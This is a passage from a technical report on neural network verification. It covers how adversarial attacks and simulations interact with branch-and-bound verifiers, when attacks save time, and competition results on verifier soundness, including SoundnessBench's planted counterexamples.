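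On the earlier margin h(x) = 0.3 − 8ReLU(x − 0.95), samples that all lie below 0.95 give an estimated lower bound of 0.3, although the true minimum is −0.1. If the planner then found a value of 0.2 elsewhere, it would discard the region that contains the best solution.

Achieved values steer this search more directly than in any of the verifiers above. By default, the planner fills three quarters of its next batch with the subdomains that have the best achieved values. It draws the rest at random, favouring low estimated bounds. To choose which side of a subdomain to split, it multiplies each side's length by a measure of how unevenly the best samples fall between its two halves. If nearly all the good samples lie in one half, the planner may soon be able to prune the other.

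Shen and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on two tasks, pushing a T-shaped object past obstacles and sorting one object out of a pile. Lower costs are better:

| Version | Pushing | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.98 | 31.05 |
| Subdomains chosen by achieved values only | 32.28 | 32.12 |
| Subdomains chosen by estimated bounds only | 32.61 | 33.25 |
| No useful lower bounds | 32.34 | 33.61 |
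| Splits chosen by side length only | 32.39 | 34.51 |

Every part helps, though on the pushing task the differences are at most 2%. Choosing by achieved values alone worked better than choosing by estimated bounds alone, and combining the two worked better than either. Reducing the share chosen by achieved values from three quarters to one quarter improved the costs slightly, to 31.86 and 30.18.

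The planner's advantage over other planners grew with the size of the problem. With a model of about 530,000 parameters and 20 steps, it reached an objective value of 34.7 (lower is better), compared with 38.9 for the best sampling method and 60.3 for gradient descent. Within 300 seconds, the exact solver found an optimal plan in 6 of 36 test settings and no plan in 27. These results show that sampled values and approximate bounds work well together for finding good trajectories, but not how far a plan is from the optimum.

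### Simulation in ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a friendly yearly competition for verifying systems that evolve over time, and one of its categories covers neural network controllers. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) took part in this category, which had 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The controllers have fewer than about 1,000 neurons, but most of the plants follow differential equations.

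A computer simulates a differential equation only approximately, so when a simulated trajectory barely leaves the safe set, the true trajectory may stay inside it, and the simulated value may not be achieved. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis, which encloses the true trajectory in a proven set, and reports a violation only if this analysis confirms it. JuliaReach picks an initial point and encloses its trajectory in the same way. CROWN-Reach, which combines α,β-CROWN's bounds with a method for differential equations, searches for violations by sampling.

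Simple starting points were enough for falsification on these benchmarks. JuliaReach falsified an airplane controller and a double-pendulum controller by starting with every state variable at its highest value, and CROWN-Reach did the same for the pendulum. None of the four descriptions mentions gradients through the time steps.

The next table gives selected results for three of the tools:

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
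|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | falsified, 7 s | falsified, 6 s | falsified, 2 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | falsified, 6 s | falsified, 1 s | falsified, 0.4 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown, 6 s | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown, 10 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | not verified |
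| Navigation, robust controller | verified, 2 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | no result listed | unknown, 7 s |

Violations took seconds to find, while some proofs took many minutes. The two pendulum controllers face different requirements, so the one labelled "more robust" can fail while the other passes.

Simulation did little to shorten the proofs. CROWN-Reach divided the initial sets evenly, into 1,024 parts for the quadrotor and 640 for the standard navigation controller. JuliaReach also fixed its divisions in advance. Splitting guided by samples, as in Reach-LP or BaB-ND, might need fewer parts, but none of the tools' descriptions includes it.

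For the quadrotor, JuliaReach's simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but its reachable set was too loose to prove this unless the initial ranges were 100 times narrower. CORA and CROWN-Reach then proved the full problem, so the gap between the simulations and the reachable set came from JuliaReach's bounds. The "less robust" pendulum controller is a similar case for CORA.

A simulated trajectory is evidence only about the system that was simulated. immrax treats the controller as reacting continuously, while the benchmarks update its output at fixed intervals. With continuous control, immrax found a trajectory that violates the single-pendulum requirement, although the other three tools verified the original system. The attitude-control benchmark is listed as falsified in the table of immrax's results but described as verified in the accompanying text.

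It is still unclear why spacecraft docking is hard to verify. CORA's simulations look stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach proved the safety requirement only after halving the range of initial velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement being nonlinear, since it limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. The simulations suggest that the proof is loose, but nobody has yet ruled out a rare unsafe trajectory at the higher initial velocities.

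## Effects on verification time

An attack can save the verifier a long search, but it adds running time on every problem it fails to settle. Its effect on total running time depends on how often it succeeds and how long the search would have taken on the problems it settles.

### The break-even point

Suppose an attack takes A seconds and finds a counterexample on a share p of the problems. Without it, the search would take B seconds on average on those problems and C seconds on the others. The average time per problem is

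search only: pB + (1 − p)C
attack first: A + (1 − p)C.

The terms with C cancel, so the attack saves pB − A seconds per problem on average. With A = 2 and B = 40, it saves 10 seconds per problem if p = 0.3 and adds 1.2 seconds if p = 0.02. The attack reduces average time only if p is greater than A/B, which is 5% here.

B is easy to misjudge because it covers only the problems that the attack would settle, so long proofs do not raise it. B can also be small if the search easily finds the same counterexamples that an attack finds easily. In the violated example g, the solution of the full triangle relaxation was already a counterexample, so an attack would have saved only one bounding step.

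The formula includes the full A seconds even for successful attacks, which usually stop early. If successful attacks take only 0.1 seconds in the example, the break-even share falls slightly, from 5% to 4.8%.

The verifier can also run the attack and the search in parallel. On separate hardware, a failed attack costs no time, and a successful one replaces B seconds with A. On a shared processor where each runs at half speed, a successful attack takes 2A seconds and a failed one still delays the search by A. The table assumes that the search always takes at least A seconds:

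| Arrangement | Mean saving | p = 0.3 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack first | pB − A | 10 s | −1.2 s |
| Parallel, separate hardware | p(B − A) | 11.4 s | 0.76 s |
| Parallel, shared processor | pB − (1 + p)A | 9.4 s | −1.24 s |

Running the attack and the search in parallel on one processor is slightly worse than attacking first in this calculation, but it helps when the search finishes very quickly. A proof that takes 0.5 seconds alone takes 1 second in parallel, compared with a total of 2.5 seconds when a failed attack runs first.

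Agate, the 2026 competition entrant that ran both in parallel, used the graphics processor for both except on very small networks. A late bug made its counterexamples invalid, and Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect answers, so its results do not show how well this arrangement works.

### How long to keep attacking

The same reasoning applies to each restart. Suppose 30% of the problems have a counterexample, each restart finds it half the time, a restart takes 0.5 seconds, and the search would need 40 seconds. Every failed restart makes it less likely that a counterexample exists:

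| Failed restarts so far | Chance that a counterexample exists | Search time that one more restart saves on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6.0 s |
| 1 | 18% | 3.5 s |
| 2 | 10% | 1.9 s |
| 3 | 5% | 1.0 s |
| 4 | 2.6% | 0.52 s |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.26 s |

The fifth restart is barely worth the 0.5 seconds it takes, but the sixth is not. On real problems, the benefit of each additional restart probably falls faster, because counterexamples that several restarts miss tend to be harder to find. Restarts run in parallel on a graphics processor also add less time than this example assumes.

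Verifiers differ widely in how much computation they use for attacks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that runs PGD for only 10 steps from one random start before branch and bound. The default attack in α,β-CROWN computes up to 6,400 gradients, 640 times as many.

An attack that runs until it succeeds or reaches the time limit can take longer than the proof. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) compares PGD with two versions of a verifier for networks that transmit data. PGD finished almost at once on vulnerable cases but ran for the full 60 seconds on robust ones, so its median time was about 60 seconds, compared with about 10 and 12 seconds for the two versions of the verifier.

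### Counterexamples, proofs and time-outs

An average over all problems mixes three quantities: the time to find a counterexample, the time to complete a proof, and the time lost when the verifier reaches its limit without an answer. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* reports them separately for α,β-CROWN on four sets of 200 image problems. The first three sets use CIFAR-10 networks:

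| Problem set | Counterexamples | Mean time | Proofs | Mean time | Time-outs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 100 | 0.1 s | 91 | 5.1 s | 9 | 200 s |
| CNN-A-Mix | 94 | under 0.1 s | 88 | 13.3 s | 18 | 200 s |
| CNN-B-Adv | 70 | 0.1 s | 95 | 17.9 s | 35 | 350 s |
| TinyImageNet | 43 | 2.4 s | 131 | 31.0 s | 26 | 360 s |

Multiplying the counts by the times gives about two minutes for all 307 counterexamples, two hours for the 405 proofs and seven and a half hours for the 88 time-outs. The initial PGD attack found all of these counterexamples, so finding them faster would save almost no time. A stronger attack would save a lot of time only if it could find counterexamples for some of the 88 undecided problems.

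The paper does not give the time that failed attacks took, but the proof times put an upper limit on it. On CNN-A-Adv, a proof took 5.1 seconds on average, including the attack. Even if the attack took all of that time, and equally long on the time-outs, it would still save time overall as long as the search needed more than about 5.2 seconds to find a counterexample. On TinyImageNet, where only 43 of the 200 problems had known counterexamples, the same worst-case calculation gives a threshold of nearly two minutes.

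The paper's results for Marabou show how long a search can take to find a counterexample. Marabou visited between 85 and 3,000 search states on average before it found one. The last column shows the longest attack that would break even, assuming it finds exactly the same counterexamples as the search:

| Benchmark | Counterexamples | Mean time to find one | Mean time to a proof | Break-even attack |
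|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 24 of 163 problems | 53.2 s | 142.2 s | 7.8 s |
| MNIST | 27 of 251 | 172.0 s | 12.8 s | 18.5 s |
| SafeNLP | 596 of 1,076 | 1.2 s | 42.5 s | 0.7 s |

On SafeNLP, a set of sentence classification problems, the break-even attack time is only 0.7 seconds, although more than half of the problems have counterexamples. This calculation leaves out the problems on which Marabou timed out. PGD found 662 counterexamples in the competition's version of the benchmark, which has 1,080 problems. If the two sets are nearly the same, PGD can find counterexamples for about 66 of Marabou's 238 time-outs. Avoiding these 20-minute time-outs would raise the break-even attack time to about 74 seconds.

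The time needed to find a counterexample can also change for reasons unrelated to attacks. The paper's new method derives facts about neuron phases during the search. On ACAS Xu it cut Marabou's average proof time from 142 to 76 seconds and produced 25 more proofs, but the average time to a counterexample rose from 53 to 116 seconds. The average over all solved problems does not show this slowdown, since it fell from 125 to 82 seconds. On SafeNLP the method found 21 fewer counterexamples. The paper attributes this to a changed search order, which can by chance make the search reach a subproblem containing a counterexample later.

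### Individual running times on ACAS Xu

Running times for individual problems also show the difference between finding a counterexample at once and having to search for it. The table gives each tool's running time, minus its startup time, on the first six ACAS Xu problems with known counterexamples in the 2026 competition. A dash means the tool did not solve the problem.

| Problem | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Bright | SuperSimple |
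|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.33 s | 16.8 s | 0.34 s | 1.21 s |
| 47 | 0.36 s | 17.4 s | 48.9 s | – |
| 48 | 0.32 s | 0.50 s | 0.35 s | 2.59 s |
| 49 | 0.47 s | – | 0.35 s | – |
| 50 | 0.31 s | 0.56 s | 0.32 s | – |
| 54 | 0.33 s | 0.13 s | 0.35 s | 0.22 s |

NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, took either well under a second or much longer to find a counterexample. The short times probably come from a quick test of a few inputs and the long ones from branch and bound, though Ladner and colleagues do not record which stage found each counterexample. On problem 47, Bright would have finished about 48 seconds sooner if the quick test had succeeded.

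α,β-CROWN took less than half a second on each of the six problems and roughly 2 seconds on the proofs nearby in the list. These counterexamples cannot come from an attack that waits 80 seconds, as in the ACAS Xu settings that MathWorks reproduces. Either the 2026 entry used different settings, or the verifier found the points by another route, such as evaluating inputs while it split the box. In both cases, moving the attack could save at most a few seconds on problems like these.

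### Competition counts

The nearest thing to a measure of what the first stages achieve alone is the 2026 result of SuperSimple, which runs only PGD and bound propagation and never splits a problem. In the competition's regular track, Ladner and colleagues report these correct answers:

| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

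SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison is rough, partly because the organisers count 24 benchmarks for α,β-CROWN and 17 for SuperSimple, and the detailed tables show SuperSimple on only 16. On those 16, α,β-CROWN found 1,087 counterexamples and 1,607 proofs, and SuperSimple found 93% and 34% as many, respectively.

SafeNLP accounts for 662 of each tool's counterexamples. Without it, SuperSimple's share on the common benchmarks is 81%. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics card, while α,β-CROWN had one. All 14 of SuperSimple's incorrect answers were on sat_relu, a benchmark built from logical formulas with known answers.

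α,β-CROWN also uses a different attack, with settings for each benchmark, and some of its extra counterexamples may come from that attack. The difference between the tools therefore does not measure what branch and bound adds to an attack alone.

The next table shows how much the value of an attack depends on the benchmark. The last column is the average search time that each second of attack must replace to break even, using SuperSimple's success rate:

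| Benchmark | Problems | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Search time needed per second of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cora | 180 | 127 | 126 | 1.4 s |
| safenlp | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 1.6 s |
| acasxu | 186 | 47 | 38 | 4.9 s |
| malbeware | 150 | 29 | 29 | 5.2 s |
| tinyimagenet | 200 | 38 | 35 | 5.7 s |
| cifar100 | 200 | 33 | 33 | 6.1 s |
| linearizenn | 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 s |
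| ml4acopf | 69 | 6 | 0 | never pays |
| soundnessbench | 60 | 45 | 0 | never pays |
| nn4sys | 194 | 0 | 0 | never pays |

Simple attacks find almost every known counterexample in cora, safenlp, malbeware and cifar100. On malbeware, a set of malware classification problems, bound propagation also proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, so nearly the whole benchmark needs no splitting. On cifar100, SuperSimple proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

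Control problems show the same imbalance. SuperSimple found all six counterexamples in cersyve, the benchmark of learned safe sets, but proved none of the six properties that hold.

Attacks fail for different reasons in the last three rows. No tool found a counterexample in nn4sys, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, so an attack only adds time. In soundnessbench, the α,β-CROWN team deliberately hid counterexamples from attacks such as PGD, so finding them requires a search or an attack better suited to those problems.

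The ml4acopf benchmark concerns power grids, and its settings were chosen using PGD so that a simple attack would not easily succeed. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box, still found three of the six known counterexamples.

Attack success rates in the competition are also a poor guide to the rates in ordinary use, because the benchmark designers partly determine them by choosing the problems. For cifar100, the α,β-CROWN team removed the problems that basic bound propagation could prove and kept about 18% with counterexamples. For a benchmark of small vision transformers, the team removed images that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. No tool found a counterexample among the remaining 200 problems, so an initial attack used part of the 100-second limit without success.

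### Speed and points

The organisers dropped the competition's bonus for speed in 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues report, and the 2026 rules kept that change.

A team competing for points therefore weighs an attack differently from a user who wants short running times. An attack that takes A seconds gains points when it finds a counterexample that the search would have missed within the time limit. It loses points on proofs that would have finished in the last A seconds. With a 100-second limit and a 2-second attack, only proofs that take between 98 and 100 seconds are at risk.

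If the attack lets the verifier solve 1% of the problems that would otherwise time out, but makes another 0.5% time out, it raises the score even if it makes the average run slower. A verifier tuned for the competition may therefore run the attack for longer than the break-even formula suggests.

### Ablations of the attack stage

A clean ablation of the attack stage would compare verification times for the same verifier on the same problems and hardware with the attack run first, run later and switched off. No published comparison covered in this report does this for α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT or a similar verifier.

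The closest tests do not measure how adding an attack changes verification time. *Out of the Shadows* switched CORA's input refinement and graphics processor on and off, but for the attack it only replaced one method with another. It compared how many counterexamples each method found in the first 50 iterations, so that running time would not affect the result.

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* kept PGD in every α,β-CROWN run. Li and colleagues give no timings for the different orders that α,β-CROWN allows.

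Results for other uses of achieved values do not provide the missing evidence. The speedups of ABONN and Oliva come from changing the search order, and BaB-Attack's running times cover only images on which strong attacks had already failed.

For most verifiers, a clean comparison of verification times with and without an attack would be simple to interpret. An attack usually leaves the search tree of a true property unchanged, so it adds only its own running time. The experiment would mainly need to record that time and, for each violated property, how long the search takes without the attack.

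For the optimisation task, *GEAR* (2026) includes an ablation showing the importance of keeping achieved values. The solver uses bound propagation on a graphics processor to find provably optimal solutions to nonlinear problems. Its simplest version copied a common verifier design, with bound propagation, input splitting and a PGD attack on the box of allowed values. It solved no problems, because solving one requires a certified lower bound as well as a good solution.

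PGD reached the optimal value in 56 of the 95 problems with no constraints beyond the box, so it was not the main obstacle. However, the solver did not keep those points as incumbents and so could not use them to discard subproblems. On problems with further constraints, PGD could return points that violated them, and the values of such points were not valid thresholds.

Adding a simplification stage and several CPU-based components raised the number of problems solved to 219. Of these, 72 needed no splitting and 147 were solved in branch and bound. The components supplied both valid solutions and proven bounds, so the increase does not isolate the effect of the incumbents. A later step made the bounds account for the constraints and solved another 97 problems.

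## Whether sampling affects soundness

A sound verifier can use attacks and simulations to guide its search, but its proof must not depend on their results, because they cannot prove a property for all inputs. The subproblems it has proved safe must together cover X, and each needs a positive lower bound that holds for every input in it.

This condition separates the safe uses of samples from the unsafe ones:

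| Use of a sample | What the verifier must still do | Can it cause a false "verified"? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on a counterexample | check the input and its margin | no |
| Choose which subproblem comes next | bound all the others | no |
| Choose where to split | bound both sides | no |
| Discard subproblems against the incumbent | prove each bound | no |
| Mark a neuron as unstable | relax or split the neuron | no |
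| Fix a neuron's phase | settle the opposite phase | yes, if it skips this |
| Use a sampled range as a neuron's limits | prove the range | yes, if it skips this |
| Take a failed attack as a sign of safety | prove the whole property | yes, if it skips this |

Mistakes in the "no" rows don't make a verifier unsound, because they can't produce a false "verified". If a verifier wrongly marks a stable neuron as unstable, it wastes time on an unnecessary relaxation, but the relaxation still contains the neuron's true behaviour. If it accepts an invalid counterexample, it may answer "falsified" for a property that holds.

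A false incumbent can make the reported minimum wrong while leaving the lower bound valid. In the three-neuron example f, the two halves have proven lower bounds of 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose that a bug produces an achieved value of 0.1, which no allowed input attains. In the optimisation task, the verifier discards both halves and reports a minimum of 0.1 with no gap, although the true minimum is 0.2. The value 0.1 is still a valid lower bound, because the verifier discarded only parts where it had proved that f is above 0.1.

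### Fixing a phase without settling the other

A verifier that treats a guessed phase as a fact can wrongly verify a property, as the violated example g shows. Suppose every attack point has x > 0, so the verifier fixes the middle neuron as active. On [0, 1], bound propagation gives a lower bound of 0.15, which is also the true minimum there. If the verifier then answers "verified", it is wrong, because g equals −0.05 at x = −0.5.

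The calculation correctly proves that g is at least 0.15 for x ≥ 0. The mistake is dropping the condition x ≥ 0. To extend the conclusion to all of X, the verifier must also prove a positive bound on the inactive side or show that this side contains no inputs. If the verifier has already proved that the neuron is always active, the inactive side contains no inputs.

Fixing many phases at once leaves fewer cases to settle than it might seem. If a verifier fixes k neurons, there are 2ᵏ − 1 other combinations of their phases, but k further subproblems cover all of them. One has the first neuron in its opposite phase, the next has the first neuron as guessed and the second in its opposite phase, and so on. For the pool of attack points in the earlier diving example, which fixed the first two neurons as active, the cases are:

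| Case | Inputs | Minimum of f | Minimum of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons active, as guessed | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| First neuron inactive | −1 to −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| First active, middle inactive | −0.5 to 0 | 0.2 | −0.05 |

For f, all three minima are positive and the proof is complete. For g, the two extra cases expose the counterexample.

In a large network, the extra cases take a lot of computation. The subproblem with only the first neuron reversed has just one phase fixed, so it is almost as hard as the original problem. Diving saves time by skipping these cases.

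### Sampled ranges and SobolBox's "unsat" answers

The range of sampled outputs always lies within the true output range. At x = −1, 0, 0.5 and 1, the values of g are 0.35, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.75. A program that took 0.15 to 0.75 as the full output range would wrongly conclude that g is always positive.

SobolBox, the black-box competition entrant, takes the interval between the lowest and highest outputs it has found as the output range, and answers "unsat" if no value in that range violates the requirement. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound" in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

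The competition's scoring doesn't separate such answers from proofs. An "unsat" answer counts as correct unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. SobolBox received credit for 204 of them in the 2026 regular track:

| Benchmark | Network inputs | "Unsat" answers credited to SobolBox | Most credited to any other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 5 | 115 | 139 |
| linearizenn | 4 | 59 | 59 |
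| tllverifybench | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| cgan | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| collins_rul_cnn | 400 to 800 | 1 | 45 |

SobolBox earned the full score on linearizenn and tllverifybench without proving anything. Nearly all of its credited answers are for networks with five inputs or fewer, where a few thousand samples cover the input space fairly well. Its only two penalties were on cgan problems that have counterexamples. The results do not show whether it missed those counterexamples or submitted invalid ones.

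The results were much worse the year before, in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues recorded 55 incorrect results for SobolBox under the main scoring and 437 under an alternative scoring with a small tolerance. Both counts include missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, so they don't measure false proofs. The difference between them shows how much the number of recorded errors can depend on the rule for accepting a counterexample.

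The probabilistic guarantees of NNV, which its Python successor n2v also offers, are stronger than SobolBox's answers and weaker than a proof.

### Tolerances for counterexamples

Counterexamples need careful checking because they often lie close to the edge of the allowed set or have a margin close to zero. Take the margin h(x) = 0.3 − 8ReLU(x − 0.95) again, with X the interval from −1 to 0.98745. The lowest margin is 0.0004, at the upper end, so the property holds. If the judges accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the limits, an attack can return x = 0.98755, where the margin is −0.0004. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another has a counterexample to it accepted.

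The 2026 rules closed this loophole for inputs but kept a small tolerance on the network's output. Opposite answers to the same problem can therefore still both score, but now only when the output is in a narrow band around zero.

The organisers describe these rules as a compromise. Running every counterexample in one fixed software version makes the outcome reproducible, but the run also has rounding error, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may count as valid only because of the version they chose. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues had already seen counterexamples that violated the property on one kind of hardware but not on another.

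Some invalid counterexamples are unrelated to rounding, such as those that Agate's late bug produced. Agate received 661 of its penalties on safenlp, which has 662 known violated properties, so its attack may well have found real counterexamples there and then spoiled them. A verifier can guard against this by reading its output file back, running the network on that exact input, and rechecking the limits and the margin before it answers.

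### Rounding in proofs and in deployed networks

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, and a bound for a large network adds up thousands of rounded terms. If the computed lower bound is 0.0000001, the true one may be negative. A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that rounding errors can only loosen the bounds. According to its description, PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, maintains floating-point soundness on ordinary processors. α,β-CROWN lets the user choose 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Using 64-bit numbers makes the errors smaller but does not by itself guarantee soundness.

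Even a perfect proof concerns the network as a mathematical function, while the deployed network runs with rounding of its own. Consider a margin that a program computes from left to right as

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 − 0.5.

Suppose a margin is computed as (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 − 0.5. In exact arithmetic the result is 0.5, and a verifier would be right to prove it positive. In 32-bit arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing and the result is −0.5. If the program subtracts the two large numbers before adding 1, it gets 0.5 again. The constants are contrived, but the example shows that the sign of a margin can depend on the precision and order of the operations.

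In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish a verifier that correctly bounds a network's exact output from one that bounds what the deployed network computes, and argue that the second task is much harder. They misled every verifier they tested by building networks that detect features of their environment, such as the precision and order of operations, and change their behaviour accordingly.

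An adversary has to design such a network, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary rounding overturns a proof. It matters most when a user verifies a network from a source they don't trust. A test run on the deployed system includes all the rounding that the proof leaves out, but it covers only one input.

### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Samples are also useful for testing verifiers. If a verifier returns "verified" for a problem with a known counterexample, it has a bug. It is difficult to find test problems whose counterexamples the verifier's own attack will miss. If the attack finds one, the verifier stops with "falsified" and never runs the code under test.

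The 2023 competition included a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image classifier. Marabou's entry verified every problem in it, but its answers later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how it used an external solver. The benchmark alone could not have revealed this, because no entrant found a counterexample in it.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks with counterexamples that they had chosen in advance. They generated random inputs with random labels from two classes. For half of these inputs they picked a nearby point as the future counterexample, with every coordinate shifted by at least 98% of the allowed change, so that it lay near a corner of the allowed box. The training combined two goals:

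- At each chosen point, the wrong class should score slightly higher than the right one. The target lead was only 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier for attacks to find.
- Everywhere else in the box, the network should classify correctly. In each training round PGD looked for new errors, and the network trained on the points PGD had found over the last 300 rounds. With only the newest points, correcting one error tended to bring back earlier ones.

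The resulting pockets of counterexamples are tiny. In one network with 25 inputs and an allowed change of 0.5, the counterexamples were on average about 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. A box with that half-width would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the allowed set, though the real pockets may be wider in some directions.

Zhou and colleagues planted 260 counterexamples in 26 networks. They then attacked each problem with AutoAttack and with PGD, allowing PGD 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. That is five million gradient steps per problem, about 780 times α,β-CROWN's default. The attacks broke 54 of the problems, which Zhou and colleagues removed, leaving 206 hidden counterexamples. The method worked worse in the networks with average pooling and the smaller allowed change, where only 1 of 20 counterexamples stayed hidden.

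### False proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou

Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers on these problems with a limit of 100 seconds each. They tested α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT with both neuron splits and input splits, and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 competition versions. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false proofs. The others did:

| Network | Allowed change, inputs | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, neuron / input splits | NeuralSAT, neuron / input splits | Marabou 2023 |
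|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 0.2, 75 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling | 0.5, 25 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh | 0.2, 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer | 0.2, 25 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer | 0.2, 75 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

The errors by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a fault in auto_LiRPA, the library that both verifiers use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and averages the values inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it returned wrong bounds, without a warning, when the window moved by a different amount. The developers fixed the fault after receiving the test cases, and both verifiers have adopted the fix.

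Agreement between verifiers, a common reason to trust a result, is weaker evidence when they share more code. Two leading verifiers agreed that these properties held, and both were wrong because of the fault in their shared code.

The cause of Marabou's false proofs remains unknown. Its developers suspect the interaction with the part of Gurobi that solves quadratic problems.

The absence of false proofs in the other cases is limited evidence of soundness, because a verifier that often answers "unknown" has fewer chances to reveal an error. On the networks with two convolutional layers, PyRAT verified 12.5% of the problems without planted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN with neuron splits verified 32.5%. The average-pooling networks with 75 inputs and an allowed change of 0.5 had ten hidden counterexamples. No verifier made a false proof on them, although the faulty code was still in place,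 probably because the bounds were too loose to prove anything even with the error.

The verifiers also found few of the hidden counterexamples, but splitting inputs helped in some cases. On the networks with sigmoid neurons, α,β-CROWN found none of the 11 counterexamples when it split neurons and 4 when it split inputs.

### How much a failed attack shows

Zhou and colleagues knew where the counterexamples in these networks were, so they could measure what share of them an attack finds. On an ordinary benchmark, the known counterexamples are only those that some tool has already found, so the measured share leaves out any that every tool misses.

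A failed attack is stronger evidence that a property holds if the attack usually finds counterexamples that exist. Suppose 30% of a set of properties are violated, and an attack finds a counterexample 90% of the time when one exists. After a failed attack, the chance that the property is violated falls from 30% to 4%. If the attack finds one only 21% of the time, as the strong attacks did on the planted problems, the chance falls only to 25%.

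Zhou and colleagues trained their networks to defeat attacks, so 21% is far too low for most networks. But a user whose only evidence is a failed attack usually doesn't know whether the true rate is closer to 21% or to 90%. Training against PGD, a common way to make classifiers robust, removes the errors that PGD finds most easily, so a failed PGD attack on such a network may be weaker evidence of robustness than the same result on an ordinary one.

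### SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition used a related benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, with 60 problems on two networks built from layers that most verifiers support. Entrants proved 14 of the properties and found counterexamples to 45, which left one unsettled:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
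| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

α,β-CROWN solved six more problems than Vibecheck but lost first place because of its one penalty. The usual relation between proofs and counterexamples was reversed. α,β-CROWN completed its proofs in under a second each, while its counterexamples took between 20 and 113 seconds. Its team also designed the benchmark, which may have helped it choose a suitable search, but Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples without that advantage.

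The penalties do not show how many false proofs there were, because the competition gives the same penalty for a wrong "unsat" and for an invalid or missing counterexample. All eight of NeuralSAT's penalties were on problems with known counterexamples, so either error could have caused them. α,β-CROWN's penalty probably came from a counterexample that the judges rejected. It was on the unsettled problem, and an "unsat" answer loses points only if another tool submits a valid counterexample, in which case the results table would list the problem as "sat".

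Developers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second overall with no recorded errors, which is encouraging, but the competition can expose a false proof only where some tool finds a counterexample.

The sat_relu benchmark avoids this limitation because its answers are known. It encodes 100 random logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable and ranges from 0 to 1. One output reaches 1 when the formula is satisfied, and the other becomes positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample must be exactly at a corner of the input box, so an attack that stops at 0.99 instead of 1 fails. SuperSimple's penalties on this benchmark were all for satisfiable formulas, which is consistent with either false proofs or attack points just short of a corner.

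Errors like those of 2023 could still go unnoticed on other benchmarks. In 2026, ACT verified all 200 problems in the same family of vision transformers on which Marabou's false proofs had gone unnoticed, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal soundness errors, because PGD filtering removed most violated properties. ACT may be better at these networks, but up to 77 of its answers have no support from any other tool. Those answers also affect the other tools' scores, because the competition scales each benchmark to the best result. α,β-CROWN therefore received 61.5 points out of 100 for its 123 proofs.

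### Comparing sampled runs with computed bounds

A sample can expose a faulty bound even when it is not a counterexample, because an achieved value below a "proven" lower bound means the bound is wrong.

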